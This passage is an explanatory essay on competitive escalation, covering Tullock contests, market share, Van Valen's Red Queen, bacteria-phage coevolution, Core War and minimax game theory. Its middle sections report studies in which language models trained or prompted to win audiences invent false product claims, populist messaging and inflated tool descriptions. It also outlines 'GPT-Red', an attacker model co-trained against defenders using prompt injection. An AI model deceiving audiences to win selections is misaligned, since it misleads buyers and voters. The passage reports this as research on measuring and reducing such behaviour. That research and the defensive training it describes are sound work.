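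Committing to 64 units leaves an expected gain of only 80 − 64 = 16, and committing to 100 uses up the whole prize. The most profitable commitment is still 25, which is why, as *Optimal Sequential Contests* notes, a two-player Tullock contest has the same outcome whether the players move together or in turn. Driving the rival out is profitable only for a contestant with some advantage. A contestant who moves first and whose effort costs half as much as the rival's does best by committing to 100 units, which costs 50. The rival then gives up, and the contestant gains the remaining 50. Effort carried over from an earlier contest, such as an established reputation, can give the same kind of advantage.

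As the number of contestants grows, they waste more of the prize's value on effort. Each of *N* contestants makes an effort of V(N − 1)/(N²c), and together they spend (N − 1)/N of the prize's value. Two contestants spend half of it and ten spend 90%, so if the prize is 100, each of the ten spends 9 for a one-in-ten chance of winning. When contestants move one after another, *Optimal Sequential Contests* finds that even a few of them can use up almost all of the prize's value.

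These shares depend on how effort affects costs and the chances of winning. Under the formula in *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026), the share halves if cost rises with the square of effort, so ten contestants spend 45%. But *Success functions in large contests* (2024) analyzes another model with squared costs, where the share grows with the prize and can exceed 100%. Contestants who can drop out at no cost, however, have no reason to accept an expected loss.

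Effort may also decide the outcome more sharply than in a raffle. Economists model this by raising both efforts, x and y, to a power *t*, so that the chance of winning with effort x is xᵗ/(xᵗ + yᵗ). Two contestants then put in effort worth *t*/2 of the prize between them, and *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) shows that at *t* = 2 their combined effort is worth the whole prize. In the extreme case, the greater effort always wins, and no pair of efforts is stable because the side just behind would add a little and overtake. But nobody gains by putting in effort worth more than 100 for a prize of 100, so a rival who sees the other side commit 100 has no reason to exceed it.

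A lead can also discourage the side that is behind. In a best-of-three contest for a prize of 100, each side would spend 25 on a deciding battle. When A leads 1–0, winning the second battle is worth 75 to A, because a win brings the full 100 and a loss leads to a decider worth 25 to A on average. Winning is worth only 25 to B, because B would still have to fight the decider. In equilibrium A spends about 14 on the second battle and B about 5, and A wins it three times in four. Over the whole contest the two sides together spend 64 on average. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves for a broad class of such contests that expected total spending stays below the prize, although the upper limit approaches the full prize as the minimum number of battles grows.

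### What cheaper effort does

If the cost of a unit of effort falls from 1 to 0.1 for both sides, each produces V/(4c) = 250 units instead of 25. Each side puts the whole saving into producing more units, so it still spends 25, and it still wins half the time.

The fall in cost also makes any target set in units of effort out of date. At the old price, 100 units made a rival give up. At the new price, the rival's best response to 100 units is 216, and it takes 1,000 to make the rival give up. The target in money is still 100, since the 1,000 units cost 0.1 each.

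If only one side gets the cheaper effort, the two sides' efforts settle in inverse proportion to their unit costs. The side with the new method produces about 83 units and the other about 8, so the first wins 91% of the time. Each spends about 8, less than before. A contestant is therefore better off adopting the method whatever its rival does, but once both have adopted it, each is back to an expected gain of 25.

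Two recent theoretical papers apply this reasoning to AI in academia. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) models research assistants competing for a limited number of places, where AI makes it much easier to produce work that impresses a selection committee. Each applicant's work loses value as the others produce more, and everybody ends up worse off than under a binding agreement to hold back. In *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026), AI makes it easier for authors to polish papers competing for acceptance, and the effort is wasted because they all do it. Neither paper shows that AI has already had these effects, and the conclusion depends on what the extra effort produces. More polish helps nobody if the number of places is fixed, but if applicants competed by doing more useful research, the world would benefit from it whoever won the places.

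### When winning is worth any price

The model assumes that both sides know what the prize is worth and how each other's effort affects the odds, and that effort doesn't make the prize bigger. It also assumes that they care only about the average result. If one bad loss would bankrupt a firm, it may spend less, or nothing. Finally, the model assumes that the prize has a finite value, and this assumption matters most for escalation.

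*V* is the difference between winning and losing, so it includes whatever the loser suffers, and it may be enormous if the loser faces ruin or death. Equilibrium effort rises in proportion to *V*: it is 25 when *V* is 100 and 2,500 when *V* is 10,000. A side that would sacrifice anything to win has no reason to stop while it has resources left. If both sides are like this, each matches the other's increases, and only their resources limit the contest.

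But both sides have to feel this way. If winning is worth a million to one side and 100 to the other, the first spends just under 100 in equilibrium and the second about 0.01. The first side may be willing to spend any amount, but it only has to spend enough that its rival loses interest. People also claim they will do whatever it takes to win more often than they actually will. In this model, Clausewitz's state with a modest political aim has a small *V*.

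### Market share and profit

The shares of a market always sum to one, so a firm can gain share only if another loses it. The Tullock formula can describe this, with *x*/(*x* + *y*) as a firm's share of sales, *x* as its spending on winning customers and *y* as its rival's. Suppose the market brings in 100 of profit before that spending. If both firms want to maximize profit, each will spend 25, win half the customers and keep 25.

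If firm A wants as much market share as it can get without making a loss, it should spend 100. B, which still wants profit, then leaves the market, and A gets every customer but makes no profit.

A firm that wants a set profit can behave very differently. If A needs a profit of only 16, it can spend 4. B's best response is to spend 16, so A gets a fifth of the customers, worth 20, leaving it a profit of 16. A has no reason to spend more, even though B is four times its size and makes a profit of 64.

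A fixed profit target limits how much profit A seeks, but B can still put that target out of reach. A can make its target of 16 as long as B spends no more than 36. If B cares only about share and spends 64, A can make at most 4.

Two firms can both be content if each wants 40% of the market, but not if each wants 60%. To reach a 60% target, each firm has to spend one and a half times what the other spends, and that reaction is strong enough to cause the kind of runaway race Richardson described.

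Real firms often seek market share because they expect it to bring profit later, for example by lowering their costs. Seeking share is then harder to distinguish from seeking profit, but a firm that treats share as a means can still consider whether the next customer is worth the cost. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) tests this decision with large language models acting as merchants, which must win customers from rivals with different costs while choosing how much margin to keep on each sale.

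### Language models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers train language models purely to beat a competitor. The title alludes to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competition that pushes everyone to sacrifice things they value. The researchers had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories.

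For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people, played by the model GPT-4o mini, read both, explained their thoughts and picked one. In the simpler method, the researchers trained the model on the version that the majority preferred. In the other, which they call text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought. They then compared the trained models with the untrained ones on new material, and another model, GPT-4o, checked the texts for harmful content. The results for text feedback were:

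| Task | Model | Wins against the untrained model | False or misleading claims, before and after | Other harmful content, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91%, 1.27% | Not measured |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28%, 2.60% | Not measured |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70%, 7.23% | Populism: 26.69%, 29.87% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08%, 6.41% | Populism: 23.02%, 24.97% |
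| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66%, 4.79% | Unsafe encouragement: 1.60%, 1.86% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78%, 5.53% | Unsafe encouragement: 0.98%, 1.37% |

Nine of the ten measures of harm rose, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. Some of the invented details were small, such as a "silicone" watch case when the product description didn't include a material.

The paper's headline figures make the effect sound larger than it is. The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure means that the trained Llama won 56.3% of comparisons, and the deception figure is a relative rise, from about 23 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 27. The two figures also come from different training runs, and the run that gained 6.3 points raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, well within the variation between repeated checks.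 The increase in Qwen's false claims on social media, from 1.66% to 4.79%, is much harder to dismiss.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by demographic facts such as age and income instead of biographies. As before, the trained models won more often, and misrepresentation in sales and populism in elections rose. But disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

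One result fits the Tullock contest well. The text-feedback models had gained 3.2 points over the untrained models in sales, 4.0 in elections and 5.0 on social media. When El and Zou set them against models trained by the other method, they won by an average of only 0.2, 1.2 and 1.6 points. Most of the advantage disappeared once both sides were trained, but the extra false claims remained.

El and Zou's use of a simulated audience is an obvious weakness. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) collects evidence that language models are poor stand-ins for real audiences. For example, simulated readers exaggerate the effect of rewriting a headline, and simulated customers voice only half as much resistance as real people who decide not to buy. El and Zou checked one case with people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or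 56.2%. That is close to the simulated result, but the participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy, whereas real customers can return a product that doesn't match its description, such as a case that turns out not to be silicone.

Later experiments suggest that this kind of deception doesn't require a rival. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. The models' only aim was to convince a simulated juror, and no opposing lawyer took part. With a stubborn juror, the number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, because training rewarded whatever persuaded the juror. The trained models also became worse at recognising their own inventions, so some of the false claims may have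 been errors rather than lies.

Training doesn't always have this effect. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no statistically clear change in behaviour after a short run of reinforcement learning. It also found that training aimed at honesty made its model lie less often. Lying more doesn't always help a model win, either. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), where models bid against each other for work, one group of strong models won 66% of the time when the rules expressly allowed deception and 80% when they didn't mention it.

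The closest test of pure share-seeking is *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which involved no training. The researchers built two markets, each with ten real tools that collect data from Amazon or Instagram. An AI seller wrote each tool's description, and AI buyers read the descriptions to choose a tool for each of 360 questions. Sellers were told only to get selected more often in the next round. They could see every description and how often buyers had chosen each tool. The researchers had already run every tool on every question, so they knew which choices would succeed.

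With all five of the AI models that Tang and colleagues used as sellers, the tool descriptions claimed more and more, including things the tools usually failed to deliver. In seven of the ten combinations of model and market, the most capable tool lost at least ten percentage points of market share. With four of the models, buyers mostly moved to other capable tools and still got their answers. But the sellers running on Gemini 3.8 Flash copied each other's wording until buyers could no longer tell the tools apart by their descriptions. On Amazon, buyers' success rate fell from 89% to about 30%, barely above the 28% expected from choosing at random.

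Deception can also increase when goals aren't measured against rivals. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) trained models to bargain for their own gain, which is closer to seeking profit than market share, and found that deception rose along with it. The penalty for deception may matter more than the exact goal. Tang and colleagues' sellers faced no penalty for a false claim unless it lost them selections. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), a simulated marketplace lowered sellers' reputations when customers complained. The AI merchants invented product features when there was no penalty and held back when doing so lost them sales, although how well this worked depended on the model.

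## Red Queen dynamics: adapting to keep the same position

Animals and plants also compete, but they adapt through natural selection rather than by calculating what a prize is worth. Foxes catch the slower rabbits, so the faster ones leave more young, and the next generation of foxes has to be faster to eat as well as its parents did. Biologists call this mutual adaptation coevolution. It has gone on for hundreds of millions of years, far longer than any arms race or price war, so it should offer some evidence about whether such races end.

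### Van Valen's law

In 1973 the American biologist Leigh Van Valen published "A New Evolutionary Law" in a journal he had to start himself to get it printed. He had collected the lifespans of about 25,000 groups of organisms, mostly genera and families, from the fossil record. According to *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen’s Hypothesis*, he wanted to show that a group becomes more likely to die out as it ages. He found that a group's age did not affect its risk of extinction.

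Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the example of brachiopods, a kind of shellfish. In Van Valen's data 180 extinct families had lasted at least 10 million years, and four of those had lasted more than 250 million. If the risk of extinction never changes, the fraction of families still alive after *x* million years is

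l(x) = e^(−ax)

where *a* is the rate of extinction. Van Valen (1979), in *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves*, shows that half of the remaining groups then die out in every 0.693/a million years. For the brachiopods, 4/180 = e^(−240a), so *a* is about 0.016 and the half-life is about 44 million years. A family has roughly a 15% chance of disappearing in the next 10 million years, whether it is 10 million years old or 200 million.

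If the risk of extinction is constant, the number of survivors falls in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Most of Van Valen's lines were nearly straight, but some were steeper than others. Early trilobites, for example, died out about twice as fast as late ones, according to *The Original Red Queen’s Hypothesis* (Occam's Typewriter, 2010).

The result is odd because selection should remove the badly adapted groups and leave the old ones safer. Van Valen proposed that every group's surroundings keep getting worse, largely because they consist of other species. When one species improves, its competitors, predators or prey are worse off until they adapt too, and some die out first. He assumed that the gains and losses cancel out because, as he argued in *Evolution as a Zero-Sum Game for Energy*, the supply of energy is roughly constant. Each species' share of that energy is therefore positional,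 since one species can get more only if others get less.

Van Valen named his hypothesis after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that "it takes all the running you can do, to keep in the same place". The term Red Queen dynamics now covers any continual adaptation by rivals that leaves their relative positions roughly unchanged.

Palaeontologists still dispute the law. Mass extinctions show that extinction risk has varied enormously over time, and *The Red Queen Revisited* (2008) found that older genera were less likely to die out in most intervals of the marine fossil record. Van Valen knew that rates vary, but thought the variation averages out when groups from many periods are combined.

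He also showed that mixing groups with different extinction risks can make age look protective when it isn't. Suppose 100 fragile genera each have a 50% chance of dying out in any period, and 100 robust ones each have a 10% chance. In the first period, 60 of the 200 die out, which is 30%. Most of those lost are fragile, so the extinction rate falls to 24% in the second period and 19% in the third, although no genus has become safer.

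Even a perfectly constant extinction rate would not show that rivals were responsible. If a throw of the dice settled each family's fate every 10 million years, the rate would also be constant, even if species never responded to each other. The main alternative to the Red Queen is the Court Jester hypothesis, named by the palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky in 2001, which gives the main role to unpredictable changes in the physical environment, such as the climate. Digital Atlas of Ancient Life favours it, partly because fossils rarely show one species driving another to extinction. Lifespans alone can't decide between the two hypotheses, so researchers have to observe rivals responding to each other, or at least work out what would happen if they did.

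### Whether coevolution can come to rest

In a 1984 model by Nils Stenseth and John Maynard Smith, every species has a lag, the gap between how well adapted it is and how well adapted it could be in its present surroundings. Selection narrows this gap, but each improvement in one species changes the surroundings of the others and widens their lags. Species can also die out or arrive. If the physical environment stays the same, evolution can either continue, as Van Valen believed, or slow to a stop as the lags shrink. In the second case, only a physical change will start it again.

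Whether two species keep adapting to each other forever depends on how far each one's improvement sets the other back. Suppose each has a lag of 10 and makes up half of it every round, an improvement of 5. If each unit of improvement in one species sets the other back by one unit, both lags return to 10, and the two species adapt forever without gaining anything. If it sets the other back by only 0.8 units, the lags fall to 9 and then 8.1, and evolution gradually stops. Van Valen's assumption that gains and losses cancel puts the figure at exactly 1, so the endless evolution he describes would stop if the interaction were slightly weaker. In Richardson's equations, the same value separates arms races that settle from those that escalate without limit.

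*Red Queens and ESS* identifies a different assumption behind endless progress, that some traits can grow without limit and are always better when more extreme. Without such traits, a model of predators and victims predicted that evolution would come to rest instead of progressing continually. Few real traits can grow without limit. A rabbit that put all its energy into leg muscle, for example, would have none left for raising young.

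Lions and hyenas may be a case of rivals at rest. They have lived in the same parts of Africa for about three million years, and according to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life neither has changed much in build or pushed the other out, for all the killing on both sides. (Bones don't record everything, so their behaviour may have gone on changing.)

### Escalation, pursuit and cycles

Rivals that keep changing are not necessarily getting stronger. Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014), in *Running with the Red Queen*, distinguish three patterns of coevolution, which biologists call escalatory, chase and fluctuating. These patterns often operate at the same time.

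| Pattern | How the rivals change | What happens to an old defence |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | More of the same trait, such as speed or armour | It becomes too weak |
| Pursuit | New traits, such as a new poison and then an antidote to it | The enemy already has an answer to it |
| Cycles | Existing traits become common, then rare, then common again | It works again once the enemy has lost the answer |

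*Antibiotic-driven escape of host in a parasite-induced Red Queen dynamics* describes a cycle. When most hosts are of one type, the parasites that can infect that type spread. A rarer host type then does better and becomes common. The parasites that infect the old type run short of hosts, and a strain that can infect the new type takes over. In time, the first host type may be rare enough to be safe again.

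Fixed targets fail for different reasons in these patterns. In an escalation, one can at least ask how fast or how thick would be enough, but a cycle has no such quantity, because the best defence depends on which parasites are common and more of the wrong defence is useless. Yet the hosts at the end of a cycle may put no more resources into defence than their ancestors did at the start. A contest can therefore make every particular defence obsolete while the effort on each side stays within a fixed limit.

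*Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* explains how researchers can tell escalation from cycles by testing each rival against earlier versions of the other. In an escalation, today's parasites can infect hosts from any point in the past, and they infect hosts from further back more easily. In a cycle, they do best against hosts from the recent past and worse against hosts from further back, because they have lost the ability to infect those types. Wild viruses on horse chestnut leaves showed the cyclical pattern. They infected bacteria from the recent past most easily and bacteria from four months earlier in the season less easily.

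### Running for life or for dinner

The two sides in an evolutionary arms race don't always face equally strong selection. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs described one reason, which they called the life-dinner principle, in *Arms Races Between and Within Species* (1979). A fox that loses a race with a rabbit misses a meal and may still breed, but a rabbit that loses never breeds again. Selection therefore acts more strongly against slow rabbits than against slow foxes, which gives rabbits an advantage in the arms race. The principle is the biological counterpart of a contest in which the prize is worth more to one side.

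The strength of selection also depends on how often the enemies meet. Every cuckoo descends from cuckoos that fooled a host into raising them, while many of the host's ancestors may never have had a cuckoo in the nest. Selection is therefore weaker on the hosts, which may help explain why some birds feed a cuckoo chick much bigger than themselves.

Dawkins and Krebs thought such races need not go on forever. One side may drive the other to extinction, or reach its own best design and so prevent the other from reaching one. Both may settle on designs that suit them, as flowers and bees seem to have done. The two sides may also go through cycles.

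### Bacteria and the viruses that attack them

Bacteria and phages, the viruses that infect them, evolve fast enough for researchers to watch a race from the beginning. In a typical experiment, researchers grow the two together in a flask of nutrients and regularly move a small sample to a fresh flask. They also freeze some of each sample so they can later test old bacteria against new viruses, or the reverse.

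Many early experimental arms races between bacteria and phages were short. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* describes experiments, mostly with the gut bacterium *E. coli*, that lasted between half a cycle and one and a half cycles. The bacteria became resistant, and in some cases the phages overcame this resistance and the bacteria became resistant again. The last resistance usually came from a change to the surface molecule that the phage attached to. The phage had no mutation that would let it attach to the changed molecule, so the bacteria needed no further defence.

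The soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a phage called Φ2 coevolved for longer. Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey found that, over time, the bacteria resisted a wider range of phages and the phages infected a wider range of bacteria. Hall and colleagues (2011) followed the same pair further. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* reports that resistance and infectivity levelled off at intermediate values, and this escalation gave way to fluctuation. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* describes the same shift in a study of this pair over sixty rounds.

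The bacteria still had useful mutations available. Some populations contained bacteria that resisted every phage, and some contained phages that could infect every bacterium. Hall and colleagues concluded that resisting or infecting every strain had come to carry too great a disadvantage. A simple calculation shows how that could turn an escalation into a cycle. Suppose that resisting one more strain of phage always saves a bacterium 5% of its offspring, but it loses 1% for the first resistance, 2% for the second and so on. The first four resistances are worth having and the fifth only breaks even. Selection therefore favours resisting more strains until bacteria resist four. From then on, a bacterium does best by resisting whichever four strains are most common, but those strains then become rare and others take their place, which changes the best four to resist.

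The fitness penalties are inferred, and much of the evidence comes from this one pair of species, but other findings support the same conclusion. In soil, where food is scarcer than in a flask and resistance probably carries a larger penalty, the pair fluctuated instead of escalating. *Rapidly fluctuating environments constrain coevolutionary arms races by impeding selective sweeps* notes that richer environments reduce the penalty for resistance and let bacteria evolve resistance to more phages. According to *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, theory also predicts an arms race when being a generalist carries no fitness penalty.

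This is fairly good evidence against the premise that responses keep pace at every level. But the contest continued after the escalation stopped.

### Firms that learn from their rivals

William Barnett and Morten Hansen applied the idea to business in *The Red Queen in Organizational Evolution* (1996). A firm that is losing customers searches for improvements until its results are satisfactory again. But it is now a stronger competitor, so its rivals' results get worse and they start searching too. Each firm behaves like a regulator with a fixed setpoint for performance, and the firms can keep one another improving indefinitely.

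Barnett and Hansen tested this using the failure rates of retail banks in Illinois. Banks that had recently faced more competition were less likely to fail, which fits the idea that competing had taught them something. But banks that had faced more competition in the more distant past were more likely to fail, presumably because they were still doing what had worked against earlier rivals.

The failure of weak banks might explain why the survivors of recent competition look better, even if competition taught them nothing. It doesn't easily explain the harm done by old competition, because a bank that survived a hard decade long ago should also have been one of the stronger ones. These are observations of one industry in one state, and nobody assigned the banks their rivals at random.

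### Digital Red Queen

A computer experiment can control the rivals completely. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which short programs fight inside a simulated computer. The programs share a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and take turns running one instruction each. Any program can overwrite any cell, including those that hold another program's code. A program dies when it reaches an instruction that can't be run, so programs try to write such instructions where their rivals will reach them. Some copy themselves throughout the memory to be harder to kill.

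The scoring fixes the total number of points in advance. A battle between two programs awards two points at a constant rate over its length, split equally among the programs still alive. If one kills the other halfway through, the survivor gets 1.5 points and the loser 0.5. One program can score more only if another scores less, so the game satisfies Van Valen's zero-sum assumption by design.

The method, which is also called Digital Red Queen, goes as follows.

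1. Start with one program, *w₀*.
2. Ask the language model for new programs and for altered versions of existing ones. Run each in battle against *w₀*.
3. Sort the programs by how they behave, using the number of parallel processes they start and how much of the memory they touch. Keep the best of each kind, so that an unusual program survives long enough for the model to improve it, and repeat step 2 with these.
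4. Name the program with the highest score the champion, *w₁*.
5. Start a new round, in which programs have to do well in a battle against *w₀* and *w₁* together. The winner is *w₂*, the next round is against all three, and so on.

In symbols, the champion of round *t* is the program with the highest expected score against all of its predecessors:

wₜ = argmax E[Fitness(w; {w₀, …, wₜ₋₁})]

The earlier champions never change. The language model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and in early trials larger models did not do much better.

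Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round of evolution against each of 294 programs written by people, with 1,000 attempts at improvement each time. Without any evolution, a program from the language model beat an average of 1.7% of the human programs. After evolution, at least one evolved program defeated or tied with 283 of the 294, or 96.3%. But each evolved program defeated or tied with only 27.9% on average. Like the banks that had learned to beat rivals that no longer existed, these programs did well against the opponent they had trained on but poorly against most others.

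The researchers then did longer runs with 96 different starting programs. After each round, they tested the champion against 317 human programs, none of which it had trained against in the later rounds. The share that it defeated or tied with rose over the rounds. One of the best programs beat 80% and tied with another 4%. The champions of separate runs also increasingly did well and badly against the same human programs, although their code remained as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to insects and mammals evolving eyes independently.

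They also counted cycles, meaning sets of three champions in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. There were 77% fewer cycles when each new program trained against the last ten champions instead of only the latest one. A program that has to keep beating old rivals must retain the ability to do so, whereas parasites in a biological cycle can lose the ability to infect a type of host once it is rare, because they then gain little from infecting it.

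The convergence of separate races towards the same general way of playing is weaker evidence against endless change than it first appears, because part of the slowdown comes from how the experiment works. The second opponent makes up half of the field, the tenth a tenth, and the hundredth would make up 1%. Each new rival therefore changes the task less than the one before, and a program that already does well has less and less to adapt to. In nature, a new parasite can matter more than all the extinct ones put together. The races might still end if they reached what game theorists describe as a strategy that no opponent can exploit, because the last champion would then have no reason to change.

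Like Usain Bolt's record, the old champions also can be beaten but can't respond. Only a new program's successor adapts to it. A species, by contrast, faces many enemies that all adapt at once, and Kumar and colleagues suggest trying this next.

Dilution can't fully explain why the programs became more general, because they also did so when each trained only against the previous champion, which had no other opponents to dilute its influence. Nor does it explain why separate runs became more alike, which surprised the researchers. Some of that similarity may come from what the runs shared, such as the language model and the scoring. The convergence was also weak. It showed up only in the average over many runs, and the researchers estimate from the fitted curves that full convergence would take an exponentially large number of rounds. The experiment gives some reason to think that a general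 strategy can replace a long list of particular answers, at least where generality has few drawbacks, but it doesn't show that the arms race ended.

### Training an attacker and a defender together

In *Digital Red Queen*, only one side learns at a time. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI project in which both sides learn together. One language model, the attacker, tries to make other models misbehave, mainly through prompt injection, slipping instructions into the material a model reads so that it acts against its user's wishes. The attacker earns a reward when it succeeds, and the defenders earn one when they resist and still finish their original task. Training updates both sides, so each faces an opponent that keeps changing.

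In a smaller controlled run, the attacker's success rate repeatedly rose and fell as the attacker found something that worked, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on. To test whether the two were cycling through the same strategies, the researchers set attackers from different stages against earlier and later versions of the defender, much as biologists do with thawed bacteria. Later attackers did better against nearly every version of the defender, which indicates escalation.

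Defenders that trained against a learning attacker also became robust faster, and ended up more robust, than those that trained against a fixed one. Attackers that trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender and worse against others, as the single-round programs had in Core War. Even a learning attacker tended to settle on a small range of approaches when it faced only one defender, so the main run used many defenders.

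OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train its model GPT-5.6. In whole categories of attacks and tasks that the researchers had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. In a set of scenarios from a public competition, GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded less than 4% of the time, a lower rate than against any earlier model in the comparison. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that human competitors had written for that contest, except one that the researchers attributed to a grading error. On one hard class of attacks, resistance rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1, which had no training of this kind, to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

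These are a developer's results for its own product, and GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in more ways than this training. The 4% figure also calls for caution because the defender had adapted to the attacker, but the attacker had not yet adapted back. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5. It could experiment on GPT-5.6 during the test but had not yet been trained against it. A biologist who sampled a flask just after the bacteria became resistant would likewise find very few infections.

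The training took about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning (training by reward) of a production model. Wallace and colleagues plan to continue training stronger attackers against the more robust defenders. They hope this will let them "keep pace" with more capable adversaries, but they say robustness is still far from solved.

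## Games: beating an opponent and guaranteeing a result

The Core War programs in *Digital Red Queen* learned to beat particular opponents. A player can instead look for a strategy that guarantees a certain result against every opponent, even one who knows the strategy in advance. In 1928 the Hungarian mathematician John von Neumann proved that such strategies exist for a large class of games.

### The minimax theorem

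Von Neumann's minimax theorem covers games with two players and a finite number of moves, in which one player wins exactly what the other loses (game theorists call these zero-sum). It also lets players choose their moves at random. Every such game has a value, *v*. The first player has a strategy that earns at least *v* on average whatever the second player does, and the second has a strategy that holds the first to *v*. If *E(p, q)* is the first player's average winnings when the two use strategies *p* and *q*, then

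max_p min_q E(p, q) = min_q max_p E(p, q) = v

On the left, the first player commits to a strategy and the opponent picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the opponent commits first. The theorem shows that replying gives no advantage when both players choose well. The guaranteed value is the best result a player can secure in this way.

In rock-paper-scissors, let a win be worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Someone who always plays rock loses every game to an opponent who knows it. A player who picks each move at random with equal probability will, on average, win a third of the games against rock, lose a third and draw a third, for an average score of zero. The same is true against paper and scissors, so even an opponent who knows the method can't do better than break even on average. The opponent can guarantee the same average by playing the same way, so the value of the game is zero.

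Equal mixing is safe, but it earns nothing even against an opponent who plays badly. Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper would earn 0.25 a game on average, because it wins half the games and loses a quarter. But if the opponent switches to always playing scissors, the paper player loses every game. A compromise is to mix equally in four games out of five and play paper in the fifth. This earns an average of 0.05 a game against the opponent who favors rock, and loses 0.2 a game against one who always plays scissors.

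A player can't exploit an opponent who favors rock without becoming vulnerable to some other opponent. If the player's frequencies of rock, paper and scissors are *r*, *p* and *s*, the average result is *p* − *s* against rock, *s* − *r* against paper and *r* − *p* against scissors. These three numbers add up to zero, so unless all of them are zero, at least one is negative. They are all zero only if *r*, *p* and *s* are equal, so any other mix loses on average to an opponent who always plays one particular move.

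Doing no worse than the guaranteed value is therefore a fixed target, even against a perfect opponent, because the value is calculated by assuming the opponent's most damaging response. Becoming the best player in the club is a different kind of goal, as the usual way of measuring it shows.

### Exploitability and ratings

A strategy's exploitability is how far its result falls below the guaranteed value when it faces the opponent best suited to beat it. In rock-paper-scissors, it is 0 for equal mixing, 0.2 for the compromise above and 1 for always playing paper. Calculating it requires only the rules of the game and the strategy, so it doesn't depend on who else plays or whether that best opponent exists.

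An Elo rating comes entirely from results against other players. Before each game, the system converts the difference in ratings into an expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Here *D* is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. After the game, the player's rating changes by K × (S − E), where *S* is the actual score and *K* sets how fast ratings change. With *K* at 20, if two players rated 1500 play and one wins, the winner gains 10 points and the loser drops 10. A player who is 200 points ahead has an expected score of 0.76, so they gain about 5 points for a win and drop about 15 for a loss. Being the highest rated is a positional goal, and no level of skill fixed in advance can guarantee it.

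Ratings and exploitability can rank players in opposite orders. If every member of a rock-paper-scissors club plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter each, a newcomer who always plays paper scores 62.5% against them, which gives an Elo lead of about 89 points. A second newcomer, who plays all three equally often at random, scores 50% and is rated level with the club. The first newcomer is therefore rated higher, even though an opponent who always played scissors would beat that player every time, while no strategy can beat the second on average. The first will keep the lead until opponents start playing scissors more often.

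### Checkers and poker

Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, pursued both kinds of goal in checkers. His program Chinook was the first to win a world championship against humans, a positional achievement. He then kept working until he could guarantee a result. *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) reported that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, after dozens of computers had worked on the problem almost continuously since 1989. The Associated Press (2007) quoted the researchers as saying that the program can get at least a draw against any opponent, playing either colour.

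Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, but the proof needs a reply only in those that can arise when the program follows its own strategy from the start. The program doesn't need to randomise because both players can see the whole board. A future checkers genius could force Schaeffer to share first place in a tournament, but could not beat the program.

In poker, players hide their cards, so randomising matters. If a player bets only with strong hands, opponents soon learn to fold. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) covers the smallest version that people play competitively, which has two players, fixed bet sizes and a limit on raises. It still has about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points.

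The method starts from regret, which is how much better another choice would have done. Suppose a player throws rock and loses to paper. Paper would have drawn, so its regret is 1, and scissors would have won, so its regret is 2. In the next game the player throws scissors two-thirds of the time and paper one-third, in proportion to these regrets, and then adds the new regrets to the old. If two copies of this procedure play each other for long enough, their average play approaches throwing each move a third of the time. The poker program did something similar at every decision point. It also reset negative totals to zero, so that a choice that had done badly at first could return as soon as it became useful.

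The computation took 68.5 days on 200 machines. The resulting strategy, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is a compulsory bet used as the unit of stakes). To judge whether that is small enough, Bowling and colleagues imagined someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, and never makes a mistake against Cepheus. Because of luck, even this player would have about a one-in-20 chance of finishing behind. They therefore call the game "essentially" solved.

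Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in an extended version of the paper, used Cepheus to re-examine programs from earlier computer poker competitions. In thousandths of a big blind per hand, some of the results were:

| Program | Exploitability | Average loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
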